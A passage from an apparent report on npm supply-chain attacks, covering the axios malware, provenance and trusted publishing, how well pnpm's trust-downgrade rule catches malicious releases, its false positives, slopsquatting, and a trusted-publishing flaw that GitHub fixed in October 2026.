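Datadog Security Labs found that the Linux version of the axios malware crashed inside containers, which might also have protected many training runs from the attack. Attackers could easily fix this bug next time.

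### Checking where a release came from

Provenance is a signed record of which automated process built a release and from which project's code. A related feature, trusted publishing, lets a registry accept uploads from a project's registered process, so maintainers don't need to store a token. Version 1.14.0 of axios was released through trusted publishing, but the attackers published 1.14.1 directly from the maintainer's account, so it lacked the usual evidence of its origin.

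pnpm has an optional rule for this situation. It refuses a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence. Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on the 41 malicious releases and found that it would have flagged 17, including both axios releases. A strict one-day waiting period would have stopped 12 of those 17 anyway. The other five stayed online for more than a day or for an unknown time, so the rule adds something, though not much.

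The rule only works if a package has published such evidence before, and most packages haven't. Only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages in the larger set had done so before the attack. Attackers could also have passed the rule in 15 of the 17 flagged cases by adding evidence of their own. In the larger set, they published 119 malicious versions through the projects' own trusted process, and the evidence for those versions looked normal.

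The rule also blocks some legitimate releases. With it on, pnpm 10 could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of these failures came from semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version. Of the 4,516 public GitHub projects that had enabled the rule, 994 had made an exception for that release. Exceptions for one exact version are fairly safe, but a project that exempted every version of axios would also have let in the malicious 0.30.4.

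Provenance offers almost no protection against slopsquatting. A new package has no earlier releases to compare it with, and an attacker can get a genuine provenance record by building malware through an ordinary automated process. The record shows where the code came from but not whether it is safe.

The checks can also be flawed. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes research by Bloom Security, which sells security products. npm's trusted publishing identified a GitHub project by its name instead of its permanent number, which left more than 1,500 packages open to attack without stolen credentials. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.
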